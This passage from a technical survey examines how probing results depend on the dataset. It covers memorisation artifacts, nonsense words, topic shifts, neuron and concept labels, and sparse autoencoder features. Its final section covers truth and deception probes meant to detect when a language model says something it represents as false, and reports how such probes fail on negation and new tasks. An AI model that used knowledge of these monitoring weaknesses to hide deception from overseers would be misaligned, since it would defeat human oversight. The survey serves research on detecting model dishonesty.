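A probe can also succeed by memorising the labels of words that occur in both the training and test sets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, looked for this in 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe labels a stretch of text or the relation between two stretches. The tasks include tagging, recognising names and deciding whether two expressions refer to the same person or thing.

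They counted how many test items a probe could label correctly just by looking up their labels in the training set. They then removed those items and compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on a BERT that had random weights. These are some of their results for linear probes:

| Dataset and task | Test items solvable by memorising | Trained BERT on the remaining items | Random BERT on the remaining items |
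|---|---|---|---|
| English Web Treebank, part of speech | 89.7% | 79.7% | 25.9% |
| Penn Treebank, part of speech | 97.1% | 83.3% | 24.8% |
| CoNLL 2003, names | 86.9% | 88.0% | 54.3% |
| Penn Treebank, type of relation | 62.2% | 78.6% | 33.6% |
| Penn Treebank, whether two words are related | 68.0% | 64.5% | 63.1% |

The counts for parts of speech are probably too high. Common words such as "that" have several possible tags, so a probe that only looked up words would make more mistakes than these counts imply. The counts may include words that also occur in the training set with other tags.

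Removing the memorisable items lowered accuracy for both the trained and the random version of BERT, but usually more for the random one. On the English Web Treebank, part-of-speech accuracy fell from about 94% to 80% for the trained model and from about 63% to 26% for the random one, so the gap between them grew from 31 points to 54. The repeated words had raised the baseline, which made the trained model's advantage look smaller than it was. Correcting this flaw in the dataset strengthened the case that BERT encodes something useful.

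The last row of the table is an exception. A linear probe was hardly better on the trained BERT than on the random one at deciding whether two words are related. A probe with a hidden layer reached 86.7% on the trained model and 80.1% on the random one. The choice of probe therefore still matters after the correction.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed items only from the test sets, so their probes could still memorise during training. The remaining test items are also less typical, because many contain rare words. They are useful for comparing two models, but the 80% score doesn't estimate how well the probe tags ordinary text any better than the 94% score does.

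### Nonsense words

Real sentences contain clues from meaning as well as grammar. A reader given the words "dog", "chased" and "ball" can guess that the dog did the chasing without knowing the word order. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell removed most of the clues from meaning by replacing words with invented ones while keeping the sentences grammatical, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky".

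"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences to recover which words are grammatically connected, then tested them on grammatical nonsense sentences. The probes did worse on the nonsense sentences for all three models, BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For one kind of probe, the share of connections it recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. Most probes still beat their baselines, but their lead was much smaller, falling by 53% for one probe on BERT.

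The ordinary scores therefore seem to have depended partly on meaning or on familiar words. But the invented words were new to the language models as well as to the probes. BERT may have represented the grammar less accurately because it had never learned anything about these words, in which case even a perfect probe would have done worse. The test doesn't show whether scores fell for this reason or because the probe relied on meaning. The models still outperformed the baselines, which is evidence that they encode some grammar that doesn't depend on familiar words.

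### New topics

Changing the topic is a milder test, since most of the grammar and many of the words stay the same. In *Dive into the Chasm*, Waldis, Hou and Gurevych (2024) used 25,492 arguments about eight controversial topics, including nuclear energy and gun control. They trained and tested linear probes on the same topics in one setup, and in the other they tested them on topics absent from the training set.

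They compared eight language models on four tasks. The measure was macro F1, which combines two kinds of error for each label and then gives every label equal weight, however rare it is. These are the average changes when the topic was new:

| Task | Average change in macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | −0.5 |
| Relations between words | −1.2 |
| Names | −4.5 |
| Stance (for, against or neutral) | −11.0 |

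Scores for parts of speech hardly depended on the topic, and two of the models scored slightly higher on new topics. Scores for names and stance depended on it more, which makes sense because each topic has its own people, organisations and arguments. A software library produced the labels for the first three tasks, so the scores for those tasks measure agreement with that software, including its mistakes.

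Part-of-speech scores changed little on new topics, but they were much lower for words that weren't in the training set. Waldis and colleagues scored these unseen words separately. For the five models in this analysis, the score on unseen words was about 16 points below the overall score when the topics were the same as in training, and 14 points below it when they were new. Changing the topic only raised the share of unseen words from 14% to 19%. A probe can therefore seem robust in a test on new topics even though it still depends heavily on familiar vocabulary.

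The choice of topics also affected which model scored higher. Waldis and colleagues tested the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a language model from 2023, and ALBERT, a variant of BERT with 12 million parameters. On stance, Pythia scored higher than ALBERT when the topics were familiar (65.2 vs. 54.8) but lower when they were new (41.6 vs. 45.9). A version of Pythia trained on data without duplicates scored 50.4 on new topics, so model size wasn't the only factor. On parts of speech, the ordinary Pythia scored only 1.8 points lower on new topics than on familiar ones.

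### Size and balance

The number of training examples can change which layer seems to contain more information. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) trained probes to label grammatical relations using between 64 and 4,096 examples. BERT's layer 0 did better than layer 6 with up to 1,024 examples, but layer 6 did better with more. When probes had to decide whether two words are related, layer 0 did better with up to 512 examples.

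One likely reason is that a probe can quickly learn simple relations from the words themselves. The word "the", for example, nearly always has the same relation to its noun. Layer 0 represents individual words more clearly, so it has an early advantage. Layer 6 has more information about the sentence, but the probe needs more examples to use it.

ELMo's word layer produces 512 numbers per word, while the next layer produces 1,024. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that the word layer scored worse than the next layer at every training set size. When they repeated the 512 numbers, which adds no information, the word layer scored better than the next layer for training sets of up to about 2,000 examples. With all the training data, repetition made almost no difference, and the next layer was well ahead (85.7% vs. about 73%). Comparisons on small datasets may therefore partly measure how fast a probe trains.

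In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020), Steffen Eger, Johannes Daxenberger and Iryna Gurevych found that the size of the probing dataset and the type of classifier affected results for representations of whole sentences, sometimes substantially. They also found that results for English did not carry over to other languages, even with settings that had given stable results in English.

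Researchers need more test examples to detect smaller differences. Zhu and colleagues needed 4,096 test sentences to compare BERT and GloVe. But when they damaged BERT by training it briefly on scrambled text, 256 test sentences were enough to detect the damage with a task about word order. On the same task, 16,384 sentences did not reveal a reliable difference between a linear probe and one with a small hidden layer, perhaps because there was none. Commonly used probing datasets ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, so some were probably large enough to detect only the largest differences.

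The balance between labels matters as well. In one dataset that Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined, the probe has to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, and always answering "no" would be correct for 78% of the test items. Removing memorisable items from this dataset made linear probes look more accurate instead of less. After the researchers balanced the labels, accuracy fell as expected. A probe with a hidden layer then scored 85.9% on the trained BERT and 73.1% on the random one, so the trained model still had a clear advantage.

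### Proficiency and grammaticality in 2026

Two later studies of newer models seem to disagree about how well linguistic probes transfer. One used probes to predict how well a writer knows a foreign language, and the other used them to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, used 6,049 texts by language learners from nine collections in seven languages. Each text had a level on the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). The researchers merged the two highest levels, then trained five kinds of probe on seven models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters.

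First they mixed all nine collections and held out 20% of the texts for testing. Then they trained on eight collections and tested on the ninth, leaving out each collection in turn. They measured performance with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares predicted and actual levels. It penalises an error by the square of its size and corrects for chance, so guessing would score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

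The average kappa over all probes fell from 0.587 on the mixed collections to 0.379 on the missing ones. The paper reports this as a 37.9% drop, but the two averages give 35.4%. The reported percentage has the same digits as the lower score, so it may be a copying error. The paper's averages for individual models give a drop of about 39%. All three percentages are relative falls in kappa, not percentage-point falls in accuracy.

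The researchers also trained a much simpler classifier on just three features: text length, average sentence length and average word length. On the mixed collections, the probes beat this classifier by 0.141 on average. On a collection missing from the training data, they beat it by only 0.043, so most of the advantage of using activations over these simple measurements didn't carry over.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their data were minimal pairs, such as "these dogs like to jump" and "these dogs likes to jump", which differ only in the feature that makes one ungrammatical. Their probe direction was the difference between the mean activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

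In the first experiment, probes trained on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook were tested on 67 datasets from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. A probe counted as successful on a dataset if it was at least 5% more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and the difference was significant. The success rate ranged from 13% of the datasets for the smallest model to 94% for the largest Qwen3 model.

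In the second, they trained a probe on each of 40 BLiMP datasets and tested it on all 40. Each dataset covers one kind of grammatical contrast, and related datasets are grouped into phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. At the end of the sentence, leaving out the tests within a phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about 2% on average. However, probes were 6.6% more accurate within a phenomenon than across phenomena, and the difference was 14% at the word where the error becomes apparent.

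Li and Kim also checked several other explanations. The probes gave no useful signal just before the error, so they weren't picking up an earlier difference between the sentences. Similar sentence lengths and shared vocabulary explained some of the variation in accuracy, but not most of the successes. Training the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Accuracy was only about one point lower on sentences that made no sense, such as those with an impossible subject for the verb. This is reassuring after the earlier results on nonsense words, although these sentences used real words. Li and Kim plan to test invented words.

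### Why the two studies differ

The papers disagree partly because they define success differently. Li and Kim ask whether a probe still beats chance on new data, while Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan ask how much of its performance it keeps. A kappa of 0.379 could count as a success by Li and Kim's standard, since it is well above chance. So could a grammaticality probe whose accuracy fell from 70% to 63%, despite losing 7 of its 20 points above chance, or 35%. Among the five models that Li and Kim selected for their strong results, accuracy on English averaged only 66.6%.

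The datasets also differ greatly in how much a probe can rely on shortcuts. The two sentences in a minimal pair have nearly the same words, length and topic, and each pair contributes one example of each label. Knowing which dataset a sentence comes from therefore doesn't help to predict whether it is grammatical. In the learner texts, by contrast, knowing the collection makes it much easier to predict a text's level. Of the 806 Italian texts, 775 are at level A2 or B1, while a collection of 488 English essays has only one text below B1.

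The published counts can be used to estimate how much a probe could gain by recognising which collection a text comes from. With the five levels numbered from 1 to 5, a rule that predicts the rounded average level of each text's collection reaches a kappa of about 0.23 on all the texts together, even though it ignores everything else about the text. On a single collection its kappa is 0, because it makes the same prediction every time. A probe can probably recognise most of the collections, since the activations of a multilingual model are likely to reveal the language. The possible effect is large, but this estimate doesn't show how much of the drop comes from recognising collections.

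Labels are less consistent for learner texts than for minimal pairs, which linguists construct around a known rule. Some collections of learner texts averaged scores from three raters, another used comparisons by 37 online judges, and another took the level from the learner's course. A text labeled B1 in one collection might therefore have been labeled B2 in another. Even a probe that measured proficiency perfectly would then appear to make mistakes on a new collection.

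The probes also differed. Li and Kim's difference of means can't use correlations between features the way a trained probe can. Some of the proficiency probes had over 4,000 weights and fewer than 5,000 training texts, which makes overfitting likely. On the largest Qwen3 model, the average kappa of linear regression fell from 0.531 to 0.248. But probes on activations with only 768 numbers also lost much of their performance, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

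Finally, leaving a learner collection out of training often changes the language, topics, type of task and rating method at once, while most of Li and Kim's tests change only the grammatical phenomenon. When they tested English-trained probes on other languages, the success rate fell only slightly for the Llama models but drastically for two others. Probes for learner texts can also do better when less changes. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite a 2026 study by Jinwei Chi and colleagues in which probes scored essays on new questions with a kappa of about 0.67. The essays all came from similar groups of American students.

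The two studies therefore don't show that language models represent grammaticality in a general way but proficiency separately for each collection of texts. This may still be true, since proficiency combines vocabulary, grammar and style, and learners can be stronger in one than another. A fair comparison would require learner texts in several languages, written in response to the same questions, with the same mix of proficiency levels and the same raters.

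## Can the dataset change what a neuron or a concept direction appears to mean?

Researchers also use labelled examples to name parts of a network, such as calling one neuron a "horse detector". The name can depend on the examples, even though the network stays the same. In one image model, about half of the neurons studied got very different names depending on which of two photograph collections was used.

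### Naming neurons and directions

A neuron, in this context, is one of the numbers that make up a layer's activation. In image models, it usually has a separate value for each region of the image. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names a neuron after the concept it overlaps with most. The method needs images in which people have outlined the objects. Researchers run these through the model, mark the regions where the neuron is strongly active, and compare them with the outlines of each concept. The measure is intersection over union:

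IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these is true).

If a neuron is active over 100 pixels, horses cover 100 pixels, and 20 pixels belong to both, the IoU for "horse" is 20/180, or 0.11. Researchers name the neuron after the concept with the highest IoU, and usually disregard scores below 0.04.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe such methods as roughly the inverse of machine learning, because they search for a human concept that fits part of a network rather than a network that fits a human concept. In both cases, the choice of examples affects the result.

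A concept activation vector (CAV) is a probe direction under another name. Been Kim and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. To get a vector for "striped", researchers collect images with stripes and a second set, usually random images, as negative examples. The weights of a linear probe trained to tell the two sets apart form the vector v. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, give the formula for the usual next step, called testing with CAVs (TCAV):

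TCAV score = share of images in a class for which ∇h · v > 0.

Here ∇h is the gradient of the model's output for that class with respect to the activations. A score of 0.9 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a tiny step along the "striped" vector would raise the zebra output for 90% of zebra images. Researchers compare the score with the scores of random vectors to test its significance.

### One model, two sets of photographs

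In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network that classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used two sets of images with labelled objects, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images). Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

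One simple method explains a model by predicting its output from the objects labelled in each image. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for the "hockey arena" output were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard, but with Pascal they were plaything and road. The method can choose only from labelled objects, so a strange explanation may just mean that the right label wasn't available.

Network Dissection gave both an ADE20k label and a Pascal label to 123 neurons. These are some of them, with the IoU of each label:

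| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | Autobus (0.067) | Bus (0.200) |
| 172 | Car (0.055) | Bus (0.101) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) |

The paper's main text reports 60 neurons (49%) with very different labels, while the supplement reports 69 (56%) and lists them all. Some of the listed label pairs are related, such as "car" and "bus" or "waterfall" and "mountain", so the lower count may come from a stricter definition of "very different".

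Even the highest-scoring labels fit poorly. An IoU of 0.069 means that the pool tables and the active regions of neuron 239 share only about 7% of their combined area. Some labels also led by very little. On ADE20k, neuron 383 scored 0.069 for "bed" and 0.064 for "curtain", which was its highest-scoring label on Pascal.

To find such unstable labels, Yan and colleagues propose drawing 100 random samples with replacement from one dataset and recording which label wins each time. If "bed" and "curtain" each won about half the time, a researcher would know not to trust either. But like random data splits, these samples all come from one dataset, so they can't show what would happen after a switch from ADE20k to Pascal.

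### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Both labels could be correct if a neuron responds to several unrelated things. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by checking how each of the 69 neurons scored on each dataset for the label it got from the other dataset. Neuron 239, for example, scored 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k and 0 for "pool table" on Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the 0.04 threshold for both labels on the same dataset, so they concluded that multiple meanings don't explain the differences.

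However, the test could have missed some of these neurons because the datasets use different names for some objects. ADE20k calls a bus "autobus", an airplane "plane" and a train "railroad train". Of the 69 neurons, 18 have the Pascal label "bus", "airplane" or "train", and all 18 score exactly 0 for that label on ADE20k. This doesn't explain every case, though. "Autobus" was among the possible ADE20k labels for neuron 257, but it scored lower than "tent", which scored only 0.042.

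The test could also miss a concept because it is rare. Suppose that a neuron is active over 80% of the area of horses, 80% of the area of pool tables, and nothing else. In a dataset with 1,000 units of horse and 40 units of pool table, its scores are

- horse: 800 / (1,000 + 32) = 0.78
- pool table: 32 / (40 + 800) = 0.038

"Pool table" falls just below the threshold. If the two amounts were reversed, "horse" would fall below it instead. The neuron would therefore fail the test for multiple meanings on both datasets, although it responds equally well to both concepts. Differences this large are realistic, since dogs are 24 times as common in Pascal as in ADE20k.

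More than 7 of the neurons may therefore respond to both concepts. A fairer test would use images with similar amounts of each concept. But even if many neurons do have several meanings, a single label from one dataset would still be misleading because it leaves out the other meanings.

### The same neuron in four collections of text

Names for neurons in language models can be just as unstable. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. They studied the last layer, using the activation of a marker that BERT's software adds to the start of each text. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most and looked for something these had in common. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of these three collections:

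| Collection | Sentences that activated neuron 221 most |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Historical events, with a date at the start of the sentence |
| Online novels | Someone taking an object out of a pocket or bag |

Two people judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, but in only 14% of the random selections. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the collection, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four.

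Random directions in BERT's activations showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of their lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction often have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so a different group of similar sentences ranks highest in each one. The judges also added some error, as one found 0.56 patterns per list and another found 1.6.

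Every collection has ten sentences that activate a neuron most, even if none of them activates it strongly. When the researchers compared these top-ten lists from two collections for the same neuron, the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. A neuron that responds most strongly to questions about songs could have a top-ten list of historical events in a collection without such questions. That list wouldn't disprove the neuron's response to song questions, but the example shows why ten sentences from one collection aren't enough to establish a neuron's meaning.

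Some meanings seem to hold across collections. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This pattern appeared in 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and in 1.9% of pairs in all four. If the results in the four collections were independent, the expected share would be about 0.5%. But many of the words that showed this pattern most often were very common, such as "can", "is" and "was", so the result is better evidence for general directions related to grammar or style than for neurons that represent a topic.

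### Nearly perpendicular vectors

Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each of their two image sets. The vectors classified well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling", where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

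The paper gives the average cosine as 0.078 in the text and 0.087 in a figure. The 32 published values have a mean of 0.0875 and a median of 0.078, so 0.078 appears to be the median. Both correspond to an angle of about 85 degrees. Two random directions in this 512-dimensional layer typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the vectors were only slightly more similar than chance.

A low cosine doesn't prove that the vectors detect different things, since different correlations between features can also rotate a probe direction. Two perpendicular vectors can even give almost the same scores. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 10 and 1. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98 because the first feature dominates both. Testing each vector on the other dataset's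 images would be a better way to find out whether they detect the same concept.

The angle matters more for TCAV, which depends on the vector's direction. If the model's output in this example increased only with the second feature, a step along (1, 1) would raise it and a step along (1, −1) would lower it. The two vectors would get opposite TCAV scores even though they classify almost every image the same way. The low cosines are therefore a good reason to distrust conclusions about what the model uses, but weaker evidence that the vectors detect different concepts.

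Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, recommend finding a concept's direction from the difference between the mean activations of positive and negative examples instead of from a classifier's weights. They tested this on concepts they could add or remove, such as a timestamp on a photograph of skin. Comparing the activations of the same image with and without the timestamp gave them its true direction. In all three datasets, and at every layer of the network they studied, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while the classifier separated the images better.

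### Negative examples and other problems with concept vectors

A concept vector depends on the negative examples as well as the positive ones, which are meant to define the concept. Nicolson and colleagues showed this with a model that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. They made vectors for medical concepts such as "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", which describe visible blood vessels. With random images as negative examples, the classifiers for these concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. With images that experts had marked as lacking the concept, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%.

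But the second set of vectors seemed to fit their names less well. The vectors for "regular" and "irregular" vascular structures should point in different directions, yet "irregular" was the only concept that had a positive cosine with "regular" (0.11). This pattern disappeared when the negative examples were random.

The researchers suspect that the shared negative examples caused the similarity. This is easiest to see with differences of means, where the two vectors would be

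μ_regular − μ_absent and μ_irregular − μ_absent.

Both vectors point away from images without visible vessels, so both partly mean "has visible vessels". The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores, because one set was too inaccurate and the other didn't seem to represent the intended concepts.

A concept's vector can also encode where the concept appears in the example images. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, they got a vector for stripes on the left rather than stripes in general. In the melanoma study, the vector for dark borders relied mostly on the top of the image. Flipping the example images at random made the vector more accurate but changed this pattern only slightly, so the model itself may represent dark borders differently at the top.

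Concepts that usually occur together are harder to separate. The researchers trained a model on artificial images in which only triangles could be red. "Red" then got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although colour had nothing to do with the class. They think the model probably didn't use colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. The model therefore didn't need red, but red could still have raised its output for the class. The researchers had also changed the model's training images, so the result isn't an effect of the probing dataset alone.

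TCAV scores can conflict between layers of the same model, even when the dataset is the same. The vector for a ruler in the photograph had a positive influence on the melanoma output at one layer and a negative influence at another, although the two vectors' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. In a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at least a quarter of the layers gave results that conflicted with the rest for 14% of concept-class pairs.

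### Features of sparse autoencoders

Many researchers now study the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model usually names each feature from the texts that activate it most, so these names may have the same problem as the patterns in BERT's top-ten lists.

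Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested such names on Google's Gemma-3-27B by changing the language and script of a text but not its meaning. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Karne took 300 sentences and chose features that were active on both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and whose names described content. The table shows how often these features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence:

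| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian sentences about four times as often as reworded English ones. One feature named "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. The measured gap between languages is probably too large, because Karne selected features that already worked in English and Russian. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, where the difference can't come from meaning or wording.

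The experiment shows that a name such as "Olympic athletes" can correctly describe the texts that activate a feature, even though the feature stays inactive on other texts that fit the name. It doesn't show that the feature means something else in Serbian. Karne also notes that a more general feature may become active in place of the missing one, so the model may not have lost the content. Naming the same features twice, once from English texts and once from Serbian ones, would be a closer parallel to the ADE20k and Pascal experiment.

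*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes a similar problem in image models. Features that accurately detect a concept absent from the autoencoder's training data may cover only part of that concept. On Imagenette, a small set of photographs, the best combination of features had an F1 score of 0.897 (1 is perfect, and both missed examples and false alarms lower the score), while a linear classifier on the original activations scored 0.998. The two methods had different supervision, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a concept that is easy to read from the activations can be harder to recover from the features.

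## Do probes for truth and deception hold up on new datasets?

Many recent probing studies look for truth or deception instead of grammar. If a language model had a single direction for truth, a probe could reveal when the model says something it represents as false. Probes trained on simple facts often work on facts about other topics. But many fail when the wording, the task or the model's role changes, and some then score lies as more truthful than honest answers.

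### The early claim

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. *The Geometry of Truth* then argued that a linear probe is enough to do this for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and researchers began to talk about a "truth direction".

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes like Azaria and Mitchell's on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". Accuracy fell by roughly 20%, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). A possible explanation from *The Geometry of Truth*, quoted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), is that the probes found "other features that correlate with truth on their training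 data".

The blog post *How well do truth probes generalise?* reports a larger test, with more encouraging results, on Llama-2-13b-chat, a 2023 model from Meta. The test covered about 1,500 probes trained on 18 datasets, and compared each probe's accuracy on every dataset with that of the best probe trained on that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36% of the probes kept more than 80% of the best probe's accuracy, and the most general one kept 92.8% on average. This measure is lenient, because if the best probe is 90% accurate, a probe needs only 72% accuracy to keep 80% of that, and guessing between two answers would keep 56%.

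### Negated sentences

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the negation test at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on affirmative statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

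A probe needs as much information to get an AUROC of 0 as to get an AUROC of 1, so the early-layer probes must have detected something closely related to truth, probably whether the city and the country belong together.

| Statement | True? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

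Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let m be 1 if the city and country match and −1 if they don't. Suppose that a probe's score is

score = a·t + b·m,

where a and b are positive. In affirmative statements m = t, so the score is (a + b)·t and the probe works perfectly. In negated statements m = −t, so the score is (a − b)·t. If b is larger than a, the probe ranks every negated statement the wrong way round. The affirmative training data can't reveal this, because they contain no example in which t and m differ.

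Following a 2024 proposal by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each of two directions. One direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain "not". The other reverses when a statement is negated, so for these statements it separates those whose city and country match from those whose city and country don't. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation and the general one about 10%. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in the middle layers the general direction dominated.

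The model therefore seems to represent the match first and account for "not" later. In this case, the failure came from a shortcut that researchers could avoid by choosing another layer.

### More capable models

The failure also depends on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (June 2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical elements. They tested each probe on negated statements about the same topic and counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

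| Model | Topics on which the probe succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probing method. Bao's team tried four types of probe, one of them nonlinear, and got similar results with each on all but the weakest models. The probes also couldn't have created the truth direction by themselves, because they scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

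But a threshold of 0.5 is very low, since a probe that scores 0.55 is of little use. The choice of layer may also have lowered the scores for some models. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 or 13 for the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, and a later layer might have given better results.

The Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models also differ in their training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of capability. Better evidence comes from one of the researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth*, who reported in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise?* that probes transferred better in the larger models of the Llama 2 family.

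A probe could seem to detect truth by detecting how likely a text is, since true statements are often more likely. But in Llama-2-70B, truth and likelihood were negatively correlated for negated statements, at −0.63 for those about cities and −0.89 for those about translations. Probes still often transferred well to these statements, so they can't have relied on likelihood alone.

### From simple facts to other tasks

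Azizian and colleagues instead probed for whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. They used three models with up to 8 billion parameters and seven sets of questions: three on factual recall, one on reading comprehension, one on biology and two on mathematics. Probes trained on one of the factual sets also worked on the other two, but in most other cases, a probe tested on a new set did much worse than one trained on that set's own task.

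Training on more tasks didn't make probes reliable on new datasets. A probe trained on six datasets and applied to the seventh accepted, on average, 34% of the wrong answers as correct and only 52% of the right ones. A more complex probe with 16 specialised parts did no better than a linear one.

Azizian and colleagues attribute the failures to the angles between the probes, which they describe as nearly perpendicular. Most cosines were below 0.5, though the cosine for the two most similar factual sets was above 0.7. However, a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees. In the 3,584 dimensions of the main model, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 would be far above chance. The cosine also explained only 35% of the variation in how well probes transferred.

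They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the numbers in an activation. Probes for different tasks mostly used different numbers, with an overlap below 15% for most pairs. Low overlap is only limited evidence that the probes detect different things, because several numbers may carry the same information and a sparse probe could pick any of them.

The correctness of a model's answers may also be a poor test of a truth direction. A model can get a question wrong because it misremembers a name or makes a mistake in a calculation, and these errors may affect the activations differently. The model does not have to represent its answer as false in either case.

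Poulis and colleagues avoided this problem by probing statements instead of the model's answers, and some of their probes transferred surprisingly well. A probe trained on simple sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of statements about cities. Sums and cities share almost no vocabulary, so it's hard to see which shortcut could explain the transfer.

Transfer was much worse when the model had to keep track of intermediate results. Each statement in one set gave the number of cities, out of five listed, that were in a certain country. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on this set, while a probe trained on the set itself scored 0.82. The second score shows that the activations contained some information about truth that the first probe missed.

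On some tasks, even probes trained on the task itself did poorly. When the prompt asked whether an equation with three operations was correct, a probe trained on such equations scored only 0.59. A low transfer score on this task is therefore weak evidence against a general truth direction. Poulis and colleagues also didn't check whether the model itself could judge these statements correctly, and the harder statements were longer.

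The wording of the prompt also changed the results. When the researchers added the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the new probe direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes trained without the question lost a lot of accuracy at some layers when it was present. However, the question improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored 0.96 on the statements about cities when the question was included, but transferred only weakly without it. Asking the model to judge correctness may lead it to represent different tasks more similarly.

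### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

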